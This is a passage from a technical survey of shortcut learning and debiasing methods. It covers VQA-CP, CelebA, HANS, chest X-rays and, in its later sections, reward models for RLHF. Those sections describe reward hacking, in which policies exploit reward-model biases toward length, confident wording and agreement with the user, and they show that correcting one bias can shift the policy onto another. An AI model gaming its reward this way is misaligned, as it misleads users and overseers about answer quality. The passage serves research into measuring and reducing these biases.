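Teney and colleagues built this program and two other deliberately simple methods. One takes an ordinary model and rules out whichever answer it ranks highest. The other adds a training penalty. It pairs each question with a random image and penalises the probability that the model then gives to the original answer, with a weight of λ. They also held out 8,000 training questions to measure accuracy on ordinary data. The last three columns break down the score on the shifted test:

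| Method | Held-out training data | Shifted test | Yes/no | Numbers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Top answer ruled out | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

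Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Ruling out the top answer raised the overall test score by almost 2 points but cut accuracy on ordinary data by more than half. The random-image penalty with λ = 12 scored nearly 17 points higher than the ordinary model and beat learned-mixin with the entropy penalty, which scored 52.0%. Almost none of that gain came from questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, which are hard to get right by guessing. With λ = 5, accuracy on those questions rose by 2 points, so the penalty may bring a small real improvement.

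The same breakdown shows that Clark and colleagues' gain from the entropy penalty was concentrated in number questions, where learned-mixin's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 31.1%. Accuracy rose only 1.4 points on other answers and not at all on yes/no questions. Their bias-only model also received the question type, the same label that the makers of VQA-CP used to split the data.

Teney and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers check accuracy on ordinary data. Most retrain the method on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP comes, and test the new model. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so its answers are fairly balanced and inverting them has little effect. With λ = 12, the random-image penalty lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2, compared with 10.5 points on the held-out questions from VQA-CP.

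Stopping training at the best test score is also risky here. Random guesses can beat a trained model on yes/no questions, so a model may score best on them before it has learned much.

### Seven methods under the same conditions

Papers on debiasing also use different networks, datasets and tuning, so their results are hard to compare. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) reran seven methods, using the same network for every method on a given dataset and the same search over settings.

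Five of the methods use bias labels: group DRO, invariant risk minimisation, an adversary with gradient reversal, group upweighting and RUBi. Group upweighting gives more weight to rare combinations of label and bias, and RUBi is an ensemble that masks the main model's outputs with those of a bias-only model. Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling do not use bias labels.

The tests used three datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict hair colour, and gender is the shortcut. GQA-OOD consists of questions about images. In Biased MNIST, a new dataset, a digit appears in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other properties, such as the digit's colour, its position and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of the training images and are random in the test images. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups, or over common and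 rare answers for GQA-OOD. For Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, the scores of the methods with labels are averages over runs, each using labels for a different bias.

| Method | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Adversary | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
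| Invariant risk minimisation | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

No method did well on every dataset. Learning from Failure was by far the best on Biased MNIST but worse than ordinary training on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce its published CelebA results. With the original setting of q = 0.7, accuracy was 86% on the rarest group, blond men, but low on the other groups. They got the best average with q = 0.1, which amplifies the helper's bias much less.

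The averages for methods given bias labels hide large differences. On Biased MNIST, RUBi scored 49.5% when it was given the colour of the distracting shapes as the bias and 24.0% when it was given the digit's colour. When it was given the background colour, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.9%. The gap between images with usual and unusual backgrounds shrank from 31 points to 4, but the corresponding gap for the digit's colour shrank only from 36 to 34. A test that varied only the background would have made RUBi look almost free of bias.

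Giving the methods labels for more biases often lowered their accuracy. With all seven biases labeled, RUBi and the adversary scored 10%, the same as guessing, and group DRO scored 17%. Group upweighting reached 44.0%, slightly above ordinary training, although Shrestha and colleagues write that all the methods with labels scored below ordinary training. Seven properties with ten values each form ten million groups, so most groups contain no training images.

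The comparison also has weaknesses. Shrestha and colleagues trained each model on CelebA and GQA-OOD only once. For Biased MNIST, they chose the settings in a single run with the distracting shape as the named bias, then reused them for every other bias, which may explain some of the failures.

They also studied how much the results depend on the data used for tuning. To do this, they chose among trained models by a weighted accuracy,

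Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · Acc_g / Σ p_g^α,

where p_g is the share of group g in the data. With α = 1, this is ordinary accuracy on biased data, while α = 0 counts all groups equally and a negative α favours rare groups.

In their results for men in CelebA, ordinary training was 99.3% accurate on non-blond men and 42.8% on blond men, compared with 91.2% and 80.0% for group DRO. Non-blond men are about 50 times as common, so when the groups are weighted by size (α = 1), ordinary training scores higher, at 98.2% to 91.0%. When they are weighted equally (α = 0), group DRO scores higher, at 85.6% to 71.1%. Someone who tunes on ordinary validation data would therefore choose the more biased model. Accuracy on blond men varied the most with α for group upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, so the published benefit of these methods depends on having suitable validation data.

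### The luck of a training run

Two runs of the same method with the same settings can give very different results. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data.

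On HANS pairs where the sentences share only their words and that overlap is misleading, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. It varied much less on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise, because every model scored 14% or lower.

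McCoy and colleagues suspect that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so chance determines which one a run finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, cites a later finding that supports this. The runs that handled the misleading pairs well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, with no easy path of low loss between them.

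Part of the variation between runs usually comes from the particular test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this part from differences in quality between runs, using 1,000 runs per model on a paraphrase task. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data from the same source. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. The examples can't explain much of the variation on HANS either. Each kind of misleading pair has 5,000 examples, and if these were independent, sampling them would add less than 1 point of noise.

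Suppose scores on these misleading pairs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 12 points, both for a debiasing method and for ordinary training. With five runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 12 × √(2/5) ≈ 7.6 points, so a gain would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 46 runs of each. Choosing the best of five runs by test score would raise the reported score by about 14 points on average without improving the method.

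Scores over all of HANS are less noisy. If the standard deviation is 3 points, roughly what Xiong and colleagues found, and each method is run five times, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.9 points. Product of experts gains 4 to 8 points over ordinary training, or about two to four standard errors. But many debiasing methods differ from each other by only 1 or 2 points, which is too little to distinguish them with five runs each.

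### Debiased models in which the cue is easier to read

A real and repeatable gain in test scores doesn't show what changed inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether a debiased model's representation contains less information about the shortcut. They froze each trained model and fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the representation. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, using equal numbers of examples with and without this property.

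Accuracy alone is a crude measure, because two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore measured the labels' description length in bits and reported the compression:

compression = bits without the representation / bits with the representation.

In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the cue that took 167 bits would have a compression of 6.0, and the one that took 537 bits would have 1.9. A higher value means the probe can extract the cue more easily.

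They reimplemented product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation with several kinds of helper, and trained every model with five random seeds. Some of the results for word overlap, with models trained on MNLI, were:

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Misleading HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
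| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularisation, helper trained on few examples | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Product, TinyBERT trained first | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Product, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

The last column covers pairs that only share their words. With debiased focal loss, accuracy on these pairs rose from 38.9% to 74.0%, and compression of the overlap cue rose from 3.2 to 4.9. The probe needed about 0.20 bits per label with the debiased model, compared with about 0.31 with the ordinary one. The ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.8 points, but the 35-point gain is still about four standard errors.

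All the debiased models trained on MNLI had higher compression than the ordinary one, meaning the cue was easier to read from their representations. Compression also increased when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4, which gives even less weight to examples the helper solves. A general improvement in the representations is unlikely to explain these results, because the debiased models differed little from the ordinary one on nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length.

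Other results are weaker. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression of the overlap cue than the ordinarily trained model but did better on HANS. For negation words in FEVER, compression rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. Across models, the correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six of seven comparisons, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the seventh, for negation words in MNLI. Each comparison covers only six to eight models, and no correlation is statistically significant by itself. There is good evidence that these losses do not erase the shortcut, but weaker evidence that more robust models generally encode more of it.

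### Reading a cue and using it

A model may have to represent a cue to override it. Mendelson and Belinkov concede that a more readable bias is "not necessarily a bad trait", since knowing about a negation word may help a model understand the sentence. The same holds for word overlap, since a model has to notice when a hypothesis mentions someone the premise doesn't. A model that compares the sentences more carefully could therefore make overlap easier to read from its representations while relying on it less.

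Training with an overconfident bias-only model also rewards the main model for computing the cue, because the main model has to detect the cue to counteract it.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. If the last layer gives the shortcut a weight of 0, the shortcut has no effect on the prediction, even though a probe can read it perfectly. To measure whether a model uses the shortcut, researchers have to change the shortcut in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Teney and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, using altered questions or images with human-checked answers.

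Information that can be read from a representation, such as the leakage Müller and Berens measured in medical images, is still a risk if someone reuses the representation. But its presence is poor evidence about what the current classifier does.

### Representation or last layer

If an ordinary model's representation already contains the core feature, changing the last layer may be enough. Deep feature reweighting, a method developed by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, trains a network in the ordinary way and then retrains only the last layer on a small held-out set in which the shortcut is unrelated to the label. In the two-number example, ordinary training might give both numbers a weight of 1, and retraining would move the shortcut's weight towards 0. If the encoder had kept only the shortcut, retraining the last layer could not help.

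Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, change even less by adjusting only the network's output. Their task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The shortcut is a chest drain, a tube doctors use to treat the condition. In the training data, 75% of the sick patients and 25% of the healthy ones have a drain. If sick and healthy patients are equally common, 75% of patients with a drain are sick, compared with 25% of those without one. A well-calibrated network learns these different starting odds.

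Their correction moves both groups to the same prevalence π*. For a patient in group g, where the training prevalence is π_g,

new odds = old odds × [π*/(1 − π*)] / [π_g/(1 − π_g)].

With π* = 0.5, this divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the others. If the network gives a healthy patient with a drain a 60% chance of disease and a sick patient without one 40%, the correction changes these to 33% and 67%, so the sick patient now ranks higher. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve to each group's validation data and weight the sick and healthy patients equally.

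Like a product of experts, the correction divides out what the shortcut alone predicts, but it does so after training.

The test used two groups of patients. In the aligned group, the sick have drains and the healthy do not, and in the misaligned group it is the other way round. An ordinary DenseNet image classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 in the aligned group and 0.23 in the misaligned group. After recalibration, it scored 0.73 in both. If its outputs had contained no information beyond the drain, the two AUROCs would have added up to 1, and recalibration could have brought both to 0.5 at best. The network had therefore learned something about the disease, although the drain dominated its predictions.

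Kina and Petersen compare methods by the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which is low if either one is low. Recalibration raised it from 0.37 to 0.73. Deep feature reweighting reached 0.56, or 0.62 with recalibration added. Recalibration also beat the other existing methods they tested, including an adversary and an MMD penalty on the representation.

They conclude that the last layers were the main problem. That is plausible for this network, but the representation matters too. When they trained a small classifier on MedImageInsight, a large, frozen medical encoder that had been pretrained, the harmonic mean of the two groups' AUROCs was 0.75 before recalibration and 0.81 after it. Recalibration also seems to have overcorrected, since the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 in the aligned group and rose from 0.64 to 0.90 in the misaligned one. An unbiased classifier would do about equally well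 in both groups, so a drain now appears to lower the classifier's score for the diagnosis.

The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 sick and 25 healthy patients has a standard error of about 0.07, and averaging ten runs on the same images doesn't remove this uncertainty. Many of the drain labels also came from a classifier rather than a person.

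The result weakens the case for adversaries and information penalties. If the core feature is already in the representation, reshaping the whole encoder may be unnecessary, and erasing the shortcut may also remove useful information. But recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, while most adversaries and penalties need bias labels only during training. Of these methods, only those that change the encoder could help if ordinary training has failed to learn the core feature.

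### Checks for a sound evaluation

Each of these failures suggests a check that would have caught it:

- **Tuning:** Choose settings on data whose shift differs from the test's, and state openly if the test set played any part. Since the choice of validation data decided whether ordinary training or group DRO looked better on CelebA, report results for several such choices.
- **Ordinary data:** Test the same trained model on ordinary and shifted data. Retraining on VQA v2 concealed most of the accuracy that the random-image penalty cost.
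- **Test construction:** Include a baseline that knows only how the test was built, such as inverted guessing, and report each type of answer separately.
- **Other shortcuts:** Measure cues that the method did not target. RUBi almost stopped using the background in Biased MNIST but went on using the digit's colour.
- **Repeated runs:** Report the spread between runs, and train enough models for the size of the claimed gain. Five are too few for a gain of 5 points on the most variable HANS pairs.
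- **Use of the cue:** Change the cue in the input and count how many predictions change. A probe can't replace this test, because the overlap cue became easier to read in models that handled misleading pairs better.
- **A simple alternative:** Compare any method that reshapes the representation with an ordinary network whose last layer or output has been corrected, and give the scores for aligned and misaligned examples separately. The plain average of the DenseNet's two AUROCs was 0.61 before recalibration, which looks mediocre but not alarming, although the network ranked most misaligned pairs of patients in the wrong order.

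## The same methods in large language models and reward models

Most experiments so far have used a fairly small classifier trained on one biased dataset. A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone adapts it to a task. Its shortcuts can come from this pretraining, from later fine-tuning or from the prompt, and a method that changes only the fine-tuning loss can't address all of them. Many of these methods also train a second model alongside the first, and the extra compute is another obstacle.

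### Shortcuts from pretraining and prompts

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* separates "instinctive" shortcuts, preferences a model brings to every prompt, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the worked examples in a prompt. In one instinctive case, a cipher moved every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and GPT-4 scored 50% or more for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) but below 3% for all the others. An acquired shortcut can arise if most of the examples in a prompt have the same label, or if the sentences in every entailed pair share their words.

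Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so a product of experts or an adversary has no gradient to alter. At best, training with these methods beforehand could make a model less susceptible to shortcuts in the prompt. A steady preference for one label should be easier to fix, by dividing it out of the output probabilities, much as Kina and Petersen do with chest drains. That wouldn't correct for the effect of example order, though. The survey cites work in which reordering the same examples took a model from nearly the best published results to random guessing.

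The survey also cites several studies in which larger models relied more on shortcuts in the prompt. A larger model is better at learning a new rule from the examples in a prompt, so it can also be better at learning a misleading one. These studies need not contradict the result of Korakakis and colleagues, whose 3-billion-parameter T5 beat BERT-base on HANS, because that result concerns shortcuts in training data.

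### Trimming the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit a model after fine-tuning and need no second model. They subtract each weight matrix of the original model from the fine-tuned one and split the difference into a sum:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original) = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each term responds to one direction vᵢ in the input and changes the output along one direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Sun and Troitskii keep the strongest terms, drop the rest and add the trimmed update back to the original weights. For example, if an update has two terms with strengths 3 and 1, and an input activates both equally, the update changes the output by (3, 1) before trimming and by (3, 0) afterwards.

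They tested this on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets: MNLI, FEVER, the Quora duplicates and CivilComments. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, mentions of certain identity groups are correlated with the label "toxic". For each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in the gap between majority and minority groups that they achieved with a loss of less than 2 points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, with the largest on CivilComments. In the abstract, they claim a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction leaves about a third of the gap, which is a threefold reduction.

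Tuning the method requires group labels, although Sun and Troitskii describe it as label-free. The best share of terms to keep ranged from 5% to 20%, and finding it requires measuring the gap, which takes group labels. They also chose the share on the same data they report, so the reductions are probably somewhat overstated.

Their explanation is that broadly useful task patterns cause large weight changes, while weaker and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, end up in the small terms. Methods that use weak learners assume nearly the opposite, that a model learns the shortcut first. Both could be true of different data. In an extreme test, the researchers put a marker on every negative film review in the training set. The fine-tuned model scored 51% on balanced data. Trimming raised this to 87%, close to the original model's 88%, simply by undoing the fine-tuning.

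Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that a partial return to the original model may also explain some of the other gains. Dropping random terms or the strongest ones worked less well, so the order of the terms matters. But they did not try shrinking the whole update by a constant factor, which would show how much a partial return achieves by itself. They call their evidence preliminary.

### Reward models

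A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, then use its scores to steer further training of the language model, called the policy. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If r is the reward, the model's probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

p(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

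and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual choice. With rewards of 2 and 1, the first answer has a 73% chance of being the preferred one.

Reward models classify pairs of responses, so like any other classifier they can learn shortcuts from biased preferences. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases among the known shortcuts. Agreement with the user is another.

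A shortcut does more damage here than in an ordinary classifier because the policy seeks out the answers that the reward model overrates. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, on how far the policy moves from its starting point π₀. The best policy then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the longer answer becomes e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the shorter one. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking.

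### A product of experts against length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train a reward model together with a bias-only model that is meant to capture length. For a pair of answers, multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising is the same as adding their rewards:

p̂(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−[(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))]),

where b is the bias-only model's reward. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 70% of the time. The bias-only model can explain this with a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the main model has no reason to add its own bonus for length. Only the main model's reward then trains the policy.

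Shen and colleagues limit the helper to 560 million parameters, 8% of the main model's 7 billion, so it adds little computation. They also raise its learning rate and add random noise to its word vectors to obscure the meaning. The helper does not receive the answers' length as an input.

Shen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between reward and length for three main models. With the product of experts, it fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca and only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA. When Alpaca was the policy, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model increased the average answer length on one dataset from 513 to 689, compared with 586 for the product of experts. Human judges preferred the product of experts' answers to those from ordinary training 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. However, the Shen study collected only a limited number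 of judgements.

The bias-only model may have learned more than length. With BLOOMZ models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, its accuracy in predicting human choices was within 1 point of the main model's at every size tested. Either length accounts for most of what the main model learned, or the bias-only model also learned something about the answers' quality. In the second case, the product of the two models would discount quality along with length, as happens whenever a weak learner picks up more than the shortcut.

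### Bottlenecks and ensembles

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a variational information bottleneck between a language model and its reward output. The loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B is

−log p(A preferred to B) + β · [KL(A) + KL(B)],

where the KL terms are those of the earlier bottleneck and β is its price of information.

They first tested this in a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges, so the true score of every answer was known. With an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the learned reward kept rising late in training while the true score fell. With the bottleneck, both kept rising, even when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the preferences.

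A larger comparison followed in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They trained policies with different reward models and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the bottleneck won and lost, with ties making up the rest:

| Compared with | Prompts | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
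| Ordinary reward model | Helpfulness | 58.5 / 13.9 | 75.5 / 8.6 | 71.1 / 13.4 | 40.5 / 20.1 |
| Average of an ensemble | Helpfulness | 49.2 / 15.3 | 40.3 / 20.2 | 34.8 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 21.3 |
| Averaged weights (WARM) | Helpfulness | 61.1 / 12.3 | 59.8 / 14.9 | 58.2 / 15.1 | 46.8 / 19.7 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for moving from the start | Helpfulness | 64.4 / 9.9 | 70.5 / 9.1 | 62.1 / 14.7 | 63.1 / 12.1 |
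| Ordinary, with a penalty for moving from the start | Harmlessness | 34.9 / 28.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 25.1 / 27.3 |

The bottleneck clearly wins on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the much simpler penalty on the policy does about as well, and the penalty wins with Qwen2.5 and Llama3. Miao and colleagues therefore add their own penalty. They noticed that answers that exploit the reward model lie far from ordinary answers in the bottleneck's representation, so they penalise that distance, measured relative to the normal spread. With this addition, the bottleneck's harmlessness result with Qwen2.5 changed to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses.

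These win rates don't show which shortcuts the reward model stopped using, and GPT-4's judgements may themselves depend on length or style. Like word overlap, length takes few bits to store and helps predict the label, so the bottleneck may keep it too.

The ensemble in the second row averages the rewards of several models. In all four cases, the bottleneck's lead over the ensemble was smaller than its lead over an ordinary reward model, and in most cases it was much smaller. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) summarises *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) as finding that ensembles can reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members often share systematic errors.

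Suppose each of five reward models overrates long answers by 1 point and makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging their rewards reduces the standard deviation of the random errors to about 0.45 but leaves the long answers' advantage at 1 point. A pessimistic rule like that of Honda and colleagues, which here takes the lowest of the five rewards, lowers the rewards of long and short answers by about the same amount, so the advantage remains.

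WARM averages the models' weights instead of their rewards, so it needs only one model when training the policy. It did worse than the ordinary ensemble in this comparison.

### Independence from length

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the approach of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. Shortening an answer from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else is very hard, so the paper requires only that the reward be independent of length. A penalty such as the mean discrepancy between the rewards of short and long answers can encourage this independence.

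The paper acknowledges that this condition is not sufficient. A reward model could satisfy it on average while favouring long answers to programming questions and short answers to greetings.

The penalty can also apply to a model that ignores the shortcut, as with sex and diagnosis in the X-rays. Suppose half of the answers to a set of maths problems leave out a necessary step, and that 80% of the complete answers are long and 80% of the incomplete ones are short. A reward model that gives 1 point for the step and ignores length will average 0.8 on long answers and 0.2 on short ones, a difference that the penalty counts as bias.

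*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses gradient reversal instead. It splits the representation into a part that determines the reward and a part that should not. Unusually, the adversary tries to predict the reward from the second part, which keeps information about preferences out of that part. This doesn't by itself keep information about length out of the first part, because length also predicts preferences. For that, the method relies on requiring the first part to contain as little information as possible. The experiments cover maths and open-ended dialogue and check reliance on both length and agreement with the user.

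### Five reward models and five biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five published reward models, four of them close to the best available at the time. To test for length bias, it compared an incorrect answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer of about 170 words and with a wordier correct version of about 480. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, scored the long version higher. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove this bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

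Their repair needs no retraining. They average the reward model's representations of wordy answers and of concise ones, take the difference between the two averages and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from each representation h:

h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If h = (2, 1) and p = (0.6, 0.8), then p · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p.

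For the DeBERTa model, this lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on data unlike the data used to find the direction. In a second test, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers, and the average strength of the correlation among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

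The same approach worked for hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and removing the hedging direction reduced this drop. Results for stated confidence were mixed. Completely removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose confidence had already been fairly informative. The models also favoured answers in certain positions, and the repair significantly reduced this bias in three of the five.

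Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement with the user could not reduce this without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement seems to overlap with signals that these models need, as with the adversary that had to erase "sleeping" from a sentence about a sleeping dog.

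Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend on how closely an answer matches the writing style of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They did not offer a repair for this bias. Neither their other repairs nor the product of experts above targeted formatting, which is among the best-known shortcuts.

### When a length penalty makes a policy overconfident

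Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that fixing one shortcut in a reward model can shift the policy onto another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

With λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer has to earn 4 more points to be worthwhile. The table compares training without the penalty and with the strongest one, averaged over four runs each:

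| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test that used only those would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues say the shift happened because hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty clearly caused the decline. But shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, so some of the lost accuracy may not come from overconfidence.

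Agreement with the user did not change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people describing a conflict in which they had been at fault. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might favour them.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. However, this figure combines prompts that need answers of different lengths, while a policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of these models the correlation was stronger than before the correction. In one case, choosing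 the best of several maths answers became 3.6 points less accurate.

They prove that a better fixed test set can't solve the problem. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, and only the starting policy differs. The correction succeeds with one starting policy, shifts the bias with another and removes too much with a third. The test scores are identical in all three cases, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The outcomes differ because the policies go on to produce answers that the test doesn't contain.

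They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model, using at least two different starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and agreement in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve found better answers after training but did not track a stated set of other biases. Even a full set of these measurements would cover only the biases someone thought to include.
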